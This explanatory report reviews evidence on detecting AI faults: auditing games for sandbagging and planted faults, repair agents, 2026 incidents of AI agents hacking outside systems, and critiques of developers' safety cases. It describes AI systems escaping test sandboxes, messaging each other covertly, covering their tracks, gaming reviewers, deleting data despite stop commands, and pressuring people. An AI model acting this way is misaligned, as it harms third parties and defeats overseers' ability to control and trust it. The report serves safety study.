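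Checkers can miss the same errors without copying each other, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose each of two checkers misses 1 percent of 500 easy errors and 19 percent of 500 hard ones, or 10 percent overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 18 errors get past both, nearly twice the 10 expected if their misses were independent across all 1,000 errors.

Different mistakes also help only if somebody can tell who is right. In Shi and colleagues' data, someone who always picked the right answer when either the unassisted raters or Sonnet had it would have scored 78 percent, about 13 points more than Sonnet alone. The researchers tried to get some of this gain with automatic rules based on how confident the raters and the model were. Across 260 combinations of tests, models and confidence measures, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points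 worse on average than always using the raters or the model, whichever was better overall.

Stronger models may share more blind spots. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. Raw agreement is a misleading measure because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. If two models have accuracies *a* and *b*, and are right or wrong independently, they are both right or both wrong a fraction *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of the time, which is 82 percent when both are 90 percent accurate. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance, and they counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

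Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model as 67 percent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model had scored 51 percent and the Qwen model 41 percent. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy, and a judge is less likely to detect a mistake it would have made itself.

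If this trend continues, two AI checkers could each get better at catching errors while the pair together catches fewer. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of errors, independently of each other, will both miss about 10 errors in 1,000. If their successors each miss only 8 percent, but their misses have a correlation of 0.60, both will miss about 51 in 1,000. Goel and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier, mostly on questions with fixed answers, so their results don't show how similar today's models would be when reviewing a large piece of software.

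The evidence so far doesn't show that detection always falls as AI becomes more capable. Detection depends heavily on the task and the kind of help. In Shi and colleagues' study, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions for which Sonnet couldn't search the web. None of these studies isolated the effect of capability, which would require giving similar people the same kind of work from several generations of models and the same time to check it.

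### Looking for a planted fault

Auditors can search a model for faults instead of waiting for them to appear in its work. Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one group gives a model a secret fault and another group tries to find it.

In a game described by MATS, a research training programme, four teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model that had learned to do whatever it believed the automated raters used in training would score highly. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim, while the fourth could only send it questions and did not. Outside auditors often have no more access than the fourth team had. Training data is also an unusually good place to look in a game like this, because someone had to put the fault there.

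*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could find models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. In a trial game, auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging. They caught one because its programming errors were obviously deliberate. They suspected the other after it stated that ice is a mixture of gases, but it didn't make such mistakes consistently when they reran the test. They didn't flag any of the other three models. In the main game, however, the auditors couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

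*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) later tested the methods Anthropic applies to its own models before release. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and did not flag either of the two normal ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the test covered only the easier case.

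AI investigators can work through many more models than people can. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for them to practise on, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The investigators did best with tools for questioning a model and less well with tools for examining its internal workings.

Redwood Research points out that an audit lowers the estimated risk only if it would reliably have caught a misaligned model. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and the auditors never accuse a sound one. If they catch 90 percent of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.4 percent. If they catch 20 percent, a clean result lowers it only to about 17 percent.

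### Faults that nobody planted

Planting faults lets researchers calculate a detection rate, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers have to choose faults that others could recognise, and auditors in a game have good reason to suspect that something is wrong.

An earlier method for reading a model's internal activity had almost perfectly detected bad programs from a model with a planted fault. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own models, whose misleading behaviour nobody had deliberately planted, and it did little better than guessing. The training bugs make those models unusual, but a detector that works only on planted faults would still be unreliable for detecting accidental ones.

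*Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini models for misbehaviour that researchers had not planted. An automated auditor put the models in 17 simulated jobs where sabotage would have been tempting, and they misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs. Many of these cases came from overeagerness to reach a goal or play a role. The researchers still had to decide in advance to look for sabotage, and they had no complete list of cases to check the auditor's findings against, so it is unknown how much sabotage the auditor missed.

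Anthropic has since reported a real example of such a miss. Its models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Anthropic has now added tests for the same behaviour, which should make a recurrence easier to catch but do little to reveal new kinds of failure.

### Repairing faults that have a test

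AI agents are already fairly good at fixing a fault once somebody knows how to measure it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures, including deception, flattery and inventing unsupported claims. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and kept improving the methods that scored best.

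The researchers kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The methods the researchers picked for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Scoring the agents on several tests at once mattered because improvements made for a single test didn't carry over well.

On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers could submit ideas but couldn't see the results and revise them. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is probably partly luck.

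In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, and raised its alignment score to 65 percent. The version that Anthropic released after its full training scored 72 percent. This result gives some support to MacAskill's hope that each generation of AI can help align the next, at least when the two are close in ability and people have already chosen what to measure.

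The safeguards in the main experiment could also miss problems. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but with only a few hundred questions per test, they could reliably detect only large losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten chosen repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed the check.

Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. In a few cases, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the repairs the researchers reported came from cheating. But Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, made the final judgment on whether an agent had cheated, so the count could leave out cheating that this model tends to overlook.

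Chen and colleagues say their method can't yet handle failures that have no test, either because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Other failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt at a repair would take far longer than half an hour. In both cases, somebody has to notice the failure and find a way to measure it before the agents can start repairing it.

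## How quickly failures in deployed and tested systems were noticed

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems, mostly while the companies were testing how well the agents could hack. Nobody had planted these faults, and the people responsible didn't know there was anything to find. The incidents therefore show how long real failures went unnoticed, where the dates of both the failure and its discovery are public.

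### The incidents and their dates

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and those for Hugging Face come mainly from a technical report by OpenAI. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* gives the date OpenAI told the Australian government about a break-in there. Sharma's *From chatbots to hackers* (2026) gives the date of Anthropic's first review.

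| Incident | Failure | Noticed | By whom | Disclosed | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 13 July at the latest; 20 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI | 16 July; 21 July | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and took private code and login details | OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the main model involved |
| OpenAI agent enters a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June | 10 September at the latest | OpenAI | 24 September | Agent reached non-public files, but no personal data | Government investigation |
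| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic | 30 July | Unauthorised access; a harmful program ran on 15 computers | Anthropic told the organisations |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 hacks outside systems | January | August | Anthropic | 9 September | Probably no worse than the other three, according to Anthropic | Anthropic told those affected and asked METR to investigate |
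| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Not stated | Not stated | 18 September | Unauthorised access | Not stated |
| Meta model enters another company's systems | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August | Unauthorised access | Not stated |
| Agents target real people and organisations during UK government tests | 25–28 July | 5 August at the latest | UK AI Security Institute | 5 August at the latest | None known | Institute told those affected and helped remove what the agents left behind |
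| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | Not stated | Not stated | 9 October | None; the police site marked it as spam | Anthropic began changing its training |
| New OpenAI model escapes its test environment | 20 September | 25 September at the latest | OpenAI | 25 September | Not stated | OpenAI paused the model |

The exact detection lag is unknown for several of these incidents. Australian officials say OpenAI told them about the Medicare portal incident on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in, but OpenAI may have found out earlier. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them, and the Associated Press doesn't say when Google first knew.

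A company can also know about a failure for some time without disclosing it. OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*. OpenAI says the AI industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

For seven cases there is enough information to calculate a lag or a limit on it.

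| Failure | Who noticed | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model publishes a harmful program on a public software site | The site | About 1 hour at most |
| Meta staff gain access to restricted data after following an AI agent's bad advice | Meta | About 2 hours at most |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Under 3 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents leave messages for one another | An OpenAI team | About 2 weeks |
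| Earliest of Anthropic's first three break-ins | Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic's January break-in | Anthropic | 6 to 8 months |

The failures noticed within hours or days were ones that the people affected could see. The Meta case in March exposed sensitive data to engineers for almost two hours, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. The failures that took longest to notice were ones that developers found by reading old records of their own tests.

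People who notice damage may not know what caused it. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the software site removed the harmful program after about an hour. Anthropic didn't discover that its model had published the program until its review in July. According to Dubach, Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and told the public three days later that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. Only OpenAI could switch off the agents, though Hugging Face could protect its own servers.

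### Three alerts before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. It ran them in closed environments without normal internet access, but let them fetch software from an internal package store. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to supply it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board.

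By 26 May, agents had used the store to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop.

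The agents' heavy use of the store made it crash late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs that someone had taken control of it. They shut it down, closed the weaknesses they had found, and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents were back on the internet by a different route. They also built a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents didn't yet realize how significant the messages between agents were.

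METR (2026) investigated the incident with Redwood Research and counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert just after noon (UTC) on 19 July, this time about agents attacking the company's internal systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, and took control of a group of OpenAI's machines.

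On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them after its own break-in, so both companies were probably investigating the same attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as several warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The June alert resembles the pressure gauge in the plumbing example, because staff received the warning but misjudged it. In July they repaired the weaknesses they knew about, but the agents found another.

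OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had switched those safeguards off in these tests to measure the models' full hacking ability.

Reuters gave a less favourable account in July, based on unnamed sources. One source said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, but Reuters couldn't establish whether this was related to the attack. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them when asked, according to the version The Straits Times carried, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

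Understanding the failure took longer than noticing it. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it linked its agents to the attack. Redwood Research says OpenAI's understanding was still changing while the outside investigators worked.

### Searching the old records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs, and within days it had found three break-ins. At ten minutes per run, one person would have needed nearly twelve years of full-time work to review them all, so Anthropic used an AI agent to search the records.

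ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic missed a set of runs in its first review in which models had internet access, including the January break-in. Anthropic found them in August, while collecting records to share with METR. It had missed the break-in even though it knew what kind of failure it was looking for and had the evidence in its own files.

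Arent, who attended a talk by two OpenAI researchers in August, noted that the company had reviewed over 7 billion records of agents at work, about 50,000 times as many as Anthropic. OpenAI later said it had notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents' behaviour. It has started with the more serious cases, so the number may grow.

Outsiders found some of the cases first. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, searched public records of requests to a web security service and found signs of agents probing websites as early as 6 March, more than four months before the attack on Hugging Face. On 28 September, it told the Canadian government about failed attempts to hack a national archive on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts resembled other activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

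The security company Asymmetric Security reported on 1 October that OpenAI agents had probed 55 more websites between March and September. It had investigated for only 48 hours, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026). Outsiders found many cases quickly, which suggests that much of the evidence had been available to anyone who looked.

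Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models attacked outside organisations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that for one test, its engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real website. The model had internet access, and in a handful of runs it attacked the real website instead of the simulated one.

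When several developers use the same testing company, one mistake by that company can affect them all, and they may all miss it for months. But once one developer finds the mistake, the others can check for it. Meta disclosed its case six days after Anthropic's announcement, and Irregular said both cases involved the same problem with the test environment.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the unreleased model that led the attack. The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced stricter monitoring and security and a two-week halt to some work on its most advanced models. The companies later made further changes to their safety policies.

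In *What Also Happened*, the newsletter writer thezvi criticised OpenAI for disclosing incidents slowly but thought it had begun responding to them much faster. When another model escaped its test environment on 20 September, OpenAI paused it and told the public within five days. OpenAI had taken ten days to disclose the earlier break-in at Hugging Face.

On 28 September, OpenAI also announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests before release had shown that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's researchers raised safety concerns, and the company acted on them despite the model's improved performance.

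Checking a model before release can be too late. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The first critical try for a sufficiently dangerous model could therefore come during testing, or even training.

Similar failures continued after the July disclosures. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in a UK government hacking test took unauthorised action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). The UK AI Security Institute notified GitHub, a code-sharing site, before publishing its report. On 29 July, an OpenAI model went beyond the limits of a separate test at Irregular, CyberScoop reports. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three more events in October, when agents in another company's safety test probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff but didn't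 reach any private data.

Even after people notice a problem, telling the agent to stop may not work. On 23 October, Anthropic published a review of an incident last summer in which its Mythos 5 model, during tests by the UK institute, invented identities to pressure a person into accepting harmful code. According to the review, it was very difficult to turn the model away from the attack once it had begun, even by telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

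### Early signs, late notice

The incidents support both the prediction that warning signs would be visible and the prediction that people would notice failures late. As Barak expected, small failures came before larger ones. In May an agent left a note asking for a file, in June agents took control of an internal service, and in July they broke into another company. People at OpenAI saw part of what was happening at every stage, but they didn't grasp how serious it was until a week after the intrusion ended. Anthropic missed some of its own cases for months.

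The events at OpenAI are also weak evidence against Kokotajlo's view that no AI would take over its company's data centre and get caught before another AI took over the world. On 19 July, agents gained control of some of OpenAI's machines, and responders began stopping them the same day. This was much smaller than taking over a data centre, but it suggests that AI systems can make serious attempts to gain control and get caught.

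Barak's prediction is about systems that act on their faults while people can still stop them, as OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete their assigned tests, so they had a reason to break the rules immediately. A system that wanted to take over the world might wait, so the agents' behaviour is poor evidence about how soon people would notice a system with a long-term plan.

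METR and Redwood Research found that the agents often tried to cover their tracks, and Asymmetric Security describes agents erasing records or making them harder to find. If progress is gradual, clumsy deception of this kind should appear before skilled deception. But investigators could only study the attempts that failed, so they can't say how many succeeded.

### What 695 recorded failures include

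Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 incidents from public records and found that 152, or 22 percent, involved a failure that went undetected.

Each of the 695 items is a publicly reported case in which an AI agent in real use caused a failure or harm while dealing with people. The term "agent" covers chatbots and voice assistants as well as systems that work alone. The researchers started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. They selected 979 by searching for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then removed 29 duplicates and 255 records that didn't fit their definition.

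The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, all of which fit the existing categories. At that rate, they would have missed about 230 records in total, roughly a third as many as they included.

A failure counts as undetected if nobody noticed the error before it affected people or the agent's later actions. In one case, a programming agent wrote a security check the wrong way round, so it blocked authorised users and let unauthorised ones in. More than 170 applications went online with the mistake, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Somebody eventually noticed every error in this category, or it wouldn't be in the databases. The 22 percent is therefore the share of known failures that people noticed late, and it doesn't measure how many failures people never notice.

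In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. One agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. In 42 incidents, a category that can overlap with the first, people tried to stop the agent and couldn't. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent delete her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and shut it down. In cases like these, noticing the failure faster would do little good by itself.

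Wang and colleagues also compared agents that work mostly alone with those that involve a person at each stage. Of the 60 cases in which people saw the failure but had no chance to stop it, 54 involved the more independent agents. But failures went undetected in a smaller share of incidents with the independent agents (38 of 242, or 16 percent) than with the others (114 of 453, or 25 percent). This doesn't show that giving agents more independence makes errors easier to notice, because a deleted database is likely to attract attention, while a small error in a report may never reach the news. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from such differences.

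### Twice the work, the same share undone

Software projects keep a more regular record of errors, because programmers often undo changes that turn out to be faulty. In July 2026, He et al. reported on AI-assisted work by 802 developers. The developers merged about twice the baseline amount of work into the shared versions of their programs. The revert rate, the share of merged work that people later undid, stayed flat.

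The developers may have produced twice as much without any loss of quality, or their work may have contained more faults, of which overstretched reviewers noticed a smaller share. These invented figures show how either could produce the same revert rate.

| | Baseline | Twice the work, same quality | Twice the work, more faults and weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
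| Faulty changes | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Share of faulty changes that people undo | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Changes undone | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty changes that remain | 20 | 40 | 120 |

Even if quality stays the same, twice as many faults remain in the program. If checking has weakened, six times as many remain, and the revert rate does not reflect this.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give reasons to take the pessimistic reading seriously. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They also cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a position paper and doesn't measure how much checking has weakened among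 programmers. Planting errors, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend, would help decide between the two readings.

### Failures missing from the record

A record of incidents can include only failures that somebody has noticed and reported. Wang and colleagues copied their two databases on 17 June 2026. By then, an Anthropic model had broken into outside systems in January, Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and OpenAI's agents had been using their message board for five weeks. The public knew about none of this, so a count of such failures based on the databases that day would have missed them all.

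Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of how many reported incidents are missing from both. Among records with "agent" in the title, Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents in one database and 16 in the other, with six in both. The second database contained 30 percent of the incidents in the first. If it also contained 30 percent of all such incidents, there would be about 53 in total. The two databases together had 30, which leaves about 23 in neither.

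This method assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. If both rely on the same newspapers, the true total is probably higher than the estimate. The method also can't estimate the number of unnoticed failures, because those couldn't get into either database.

Public records may also omit failures that people notice quickly, because a company that catches an agent's mistake before it does harm has little reason to publicise it. The records could therefore leave out both the successes of error correction, which would make it look worse than it is, and its worst failures.

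Detection lags calculated from such records are likely to be too short for failures that people notice slowly. Suppose 100 failures happen on 1 January. People notice 50 of them after one month, 30 after six months and 20 after two years. At the end of the first year, the record contains 80 failures with an average lag of 2.9 months. The average for all 100 is 7.1 months, but nobody can calculate it until people notice the last 20.

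When Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins on 30 July, its longest known delay in detecting one was at most about 16 weeks. In August it found a break-in from January, which raised that to at least six months.

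## Developers' safety arguments and what outside reviewers found

AI companies accept that some of their models may be misaligned. Much of their written case for safety is that they will catch and repair serious faults before the harm becomes irreversible. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* makes this case openly. Its title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

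Anthropic doubts that researchers will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt at it will succeed. It therefore proposes a loop of trial and error:

1. Train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. Test it for signs of misalignment, using many methods in parallel.
3. If a sign appears, look for the cause, for example in the training data.
4. Go back to an earlier stage of training, change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and train again.
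5. Repeat until no signs remain, or change plans if the same failures keep returning.
6. Release the model and keep monitoring it. If a serious sign appears, return to step 3.

Developers' tests and monitoring include studying a model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and watching for problems after release.

The plan depends on two hypotheses. One is that the loop converges, meaning that developers stop seeing signs of misalignment after a fairly small number of rounds. The other is that the model is very likely to be aligned once the loop has converged. Anthropic isn't certain of either, and proposes the plan only for systems roughly as capable as human experts.

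Developers have already found and at least partly corrected some failures in their models. Early versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed this by adjusting the model's training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day its staff linked other OpenAI agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

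A company may also have to restart the loop with each new model. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September, was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to try further training from the same base model, which is similar to the approach recommended in step 4.

### When a clean result means little

Even if the loop always converges, the resulting model may not be safe. Suppose aligned models always pass the tests and the tests catch 90 percent of misaligned ones. Developers discard every model that fails and start again.

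| Share of attempts that produce a misaligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 47% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91% |

The tests are equally good in every row, but the rows differ in how often training goes wrong, which nobody knows in advance. Developers who fail eight times before they succeed should suspect that they are in one of the lower rows.

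The odds of ending up with a hidden fault can be worse when developers repair a model than when they start over, because a repair may remove the evidence of a fault without fixing it. For example, a model trained not to write that it plans to cheat might keep cheating without saying so. Suppose half of all repairs remove the fault, a quarter hide it from the tests, and a quarter change nothing, so developers try again. This process will leave a hidden fault one time in three.

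Anthropic acknowledges that each round of the loop favours models that can get past the tests, whether or not they are aligned. It thinks developers with a full set of excellent and varied bumpers might run the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three bumpers, even a handful of rounds could be too many.

It also suggests having researchers who know every bumper try to build a misaligned model that gets past them all. If they succeed, the bumpers aren't good enough. If they fail, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because they can try just a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned.

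In support of the plan, Anthropic wrote that thorough testing might have caught essentially every natural case of misalignment it had seen. Its models have since broken into outside systems, and its pre-release audits gave no warning. These cases don't refute the claim, since the right test might have caught them. But Anthropic didn't have that test, and error correction can act only on signs that developers look for.

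### While people can still read the work

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks this kind of trial and error has been working. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls being nervous in early 2025, when several companies' models were cheating, lying and, in experiments, using blackmail. Over the next several months, Claude models improved greatly on Anthropic's main alignment test, in which one AI tempts a model to misbehave and another judges the result. Fairly simple changes to training reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to almost zero.

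A model might score well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 much better at recognising tests, and removed that data. The finished model recognised fewer tests and misbehaved less, so Leike thinks test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement.

In January 2026, the same month Leike was writing, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, and Anthropic didn't discover the break-in until August. A score near zero covers only the misbehaviour that testers try to provoke.

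Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, also thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he argues that we can learn little from them about the hard part of alignment. People can still read a record of what a current model did and judge whether it was acceptable. This gives them ground truth, a reliable answer they can use to check their tests and repairs. They lose this once a system's work is too complex for them to understand. They can still test and repair the system, but they can't tell whether a repair worked or was needed.

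Leike largely agrees. He says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", and that many current methods won't work the same way on systems people can't understand. He argues that researchers need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They should be able to check its work because alignment research is their own field.

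Hubinger supports that plan but doesn't want to depend on it, because people may still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive. They also have to align the AI researcher first, and a race between companies may leave it too little time to do the work. A commenter on Leike's post argued that different research groups can correct one another's mistakes, but copies of one model may all make the same ones. Research also involves small judgements at every stage, so nobody could pick them all out for checking.

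Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks such as running a business, which could reward them for acquiring money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 percent. Two years later he still considered it the most serious threat, because companies had done too little of this training to learn much about it. By then he had lowered his estimate of the chance of misalignment arising from text prediction alone, from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent, because larger models had not shown the problem.

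He suggests practising on models in which researchers have deliberately planted faults, so that they know the right answer, and developing better ways to read a model's internal activity. A more capable model may be better at behaving well when observed, but it isn't clear that it would be better at keeping its intentions from showing in its internal activity.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a more optimistic researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he expected current methods to be enough. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, since progress has been smooth and no new model will gain a decisive lead. Hubinger's objection would still apply, because people learn from a failure only if they can recognise it.

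### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other AI systems check it for problems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it says so in its written reasoning.

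In early September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. This shows that a company can release a more capable model while one of its main ways of noticing faults gets worse, though it doesn't show that Astra was hiding anything.

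In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published a letter urging the company to preserve monitorability. OpenAI agreed that this was important and said that doing so would require a commitment from the whole industry, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said it had dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

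David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), resigned around the same time. He argues that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act autonomously, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to have overlapping safeguards like those at nuclear power plants. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi interprets Astra's system card as a serious warning.

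### Testing DeepMind's argument

Safety cases, or structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, come from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. The argument runs as follows:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model would need some awareness of its own situation, and would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.
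- Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
- The model therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

DeepMind justified the requirement for stealth by arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies. An AI under similar oversight would therefore need similar skill to do the same.

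In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the safety case. They praised its clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found little evidence for its claim about oversight. Two software failures caused serious damage without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

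These examples are weaker than they appear. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. The reviewers counted a loss as severe if it exceeded $1 billion, which Knight Capital's did not. CrowdStrike's did, but in another paper DeepMind reserved the term "severe" for incidents that significantly harm humanity. Still, the examples show that someone with access to an important system can do great damage through a single change that the usual checks let through.

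The reviewers argued that overseeing AI may be harder than overseeing employees because AI works faster, can produce more than people can read, and may have the same fault in every copy. They also argued that companies have a financial reason to relax their checks. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without detection. DeepMind had not said who would approve the AI's actions or how quickly anyone could stop it, so outsiders could not judge whether the oversight was adequate.

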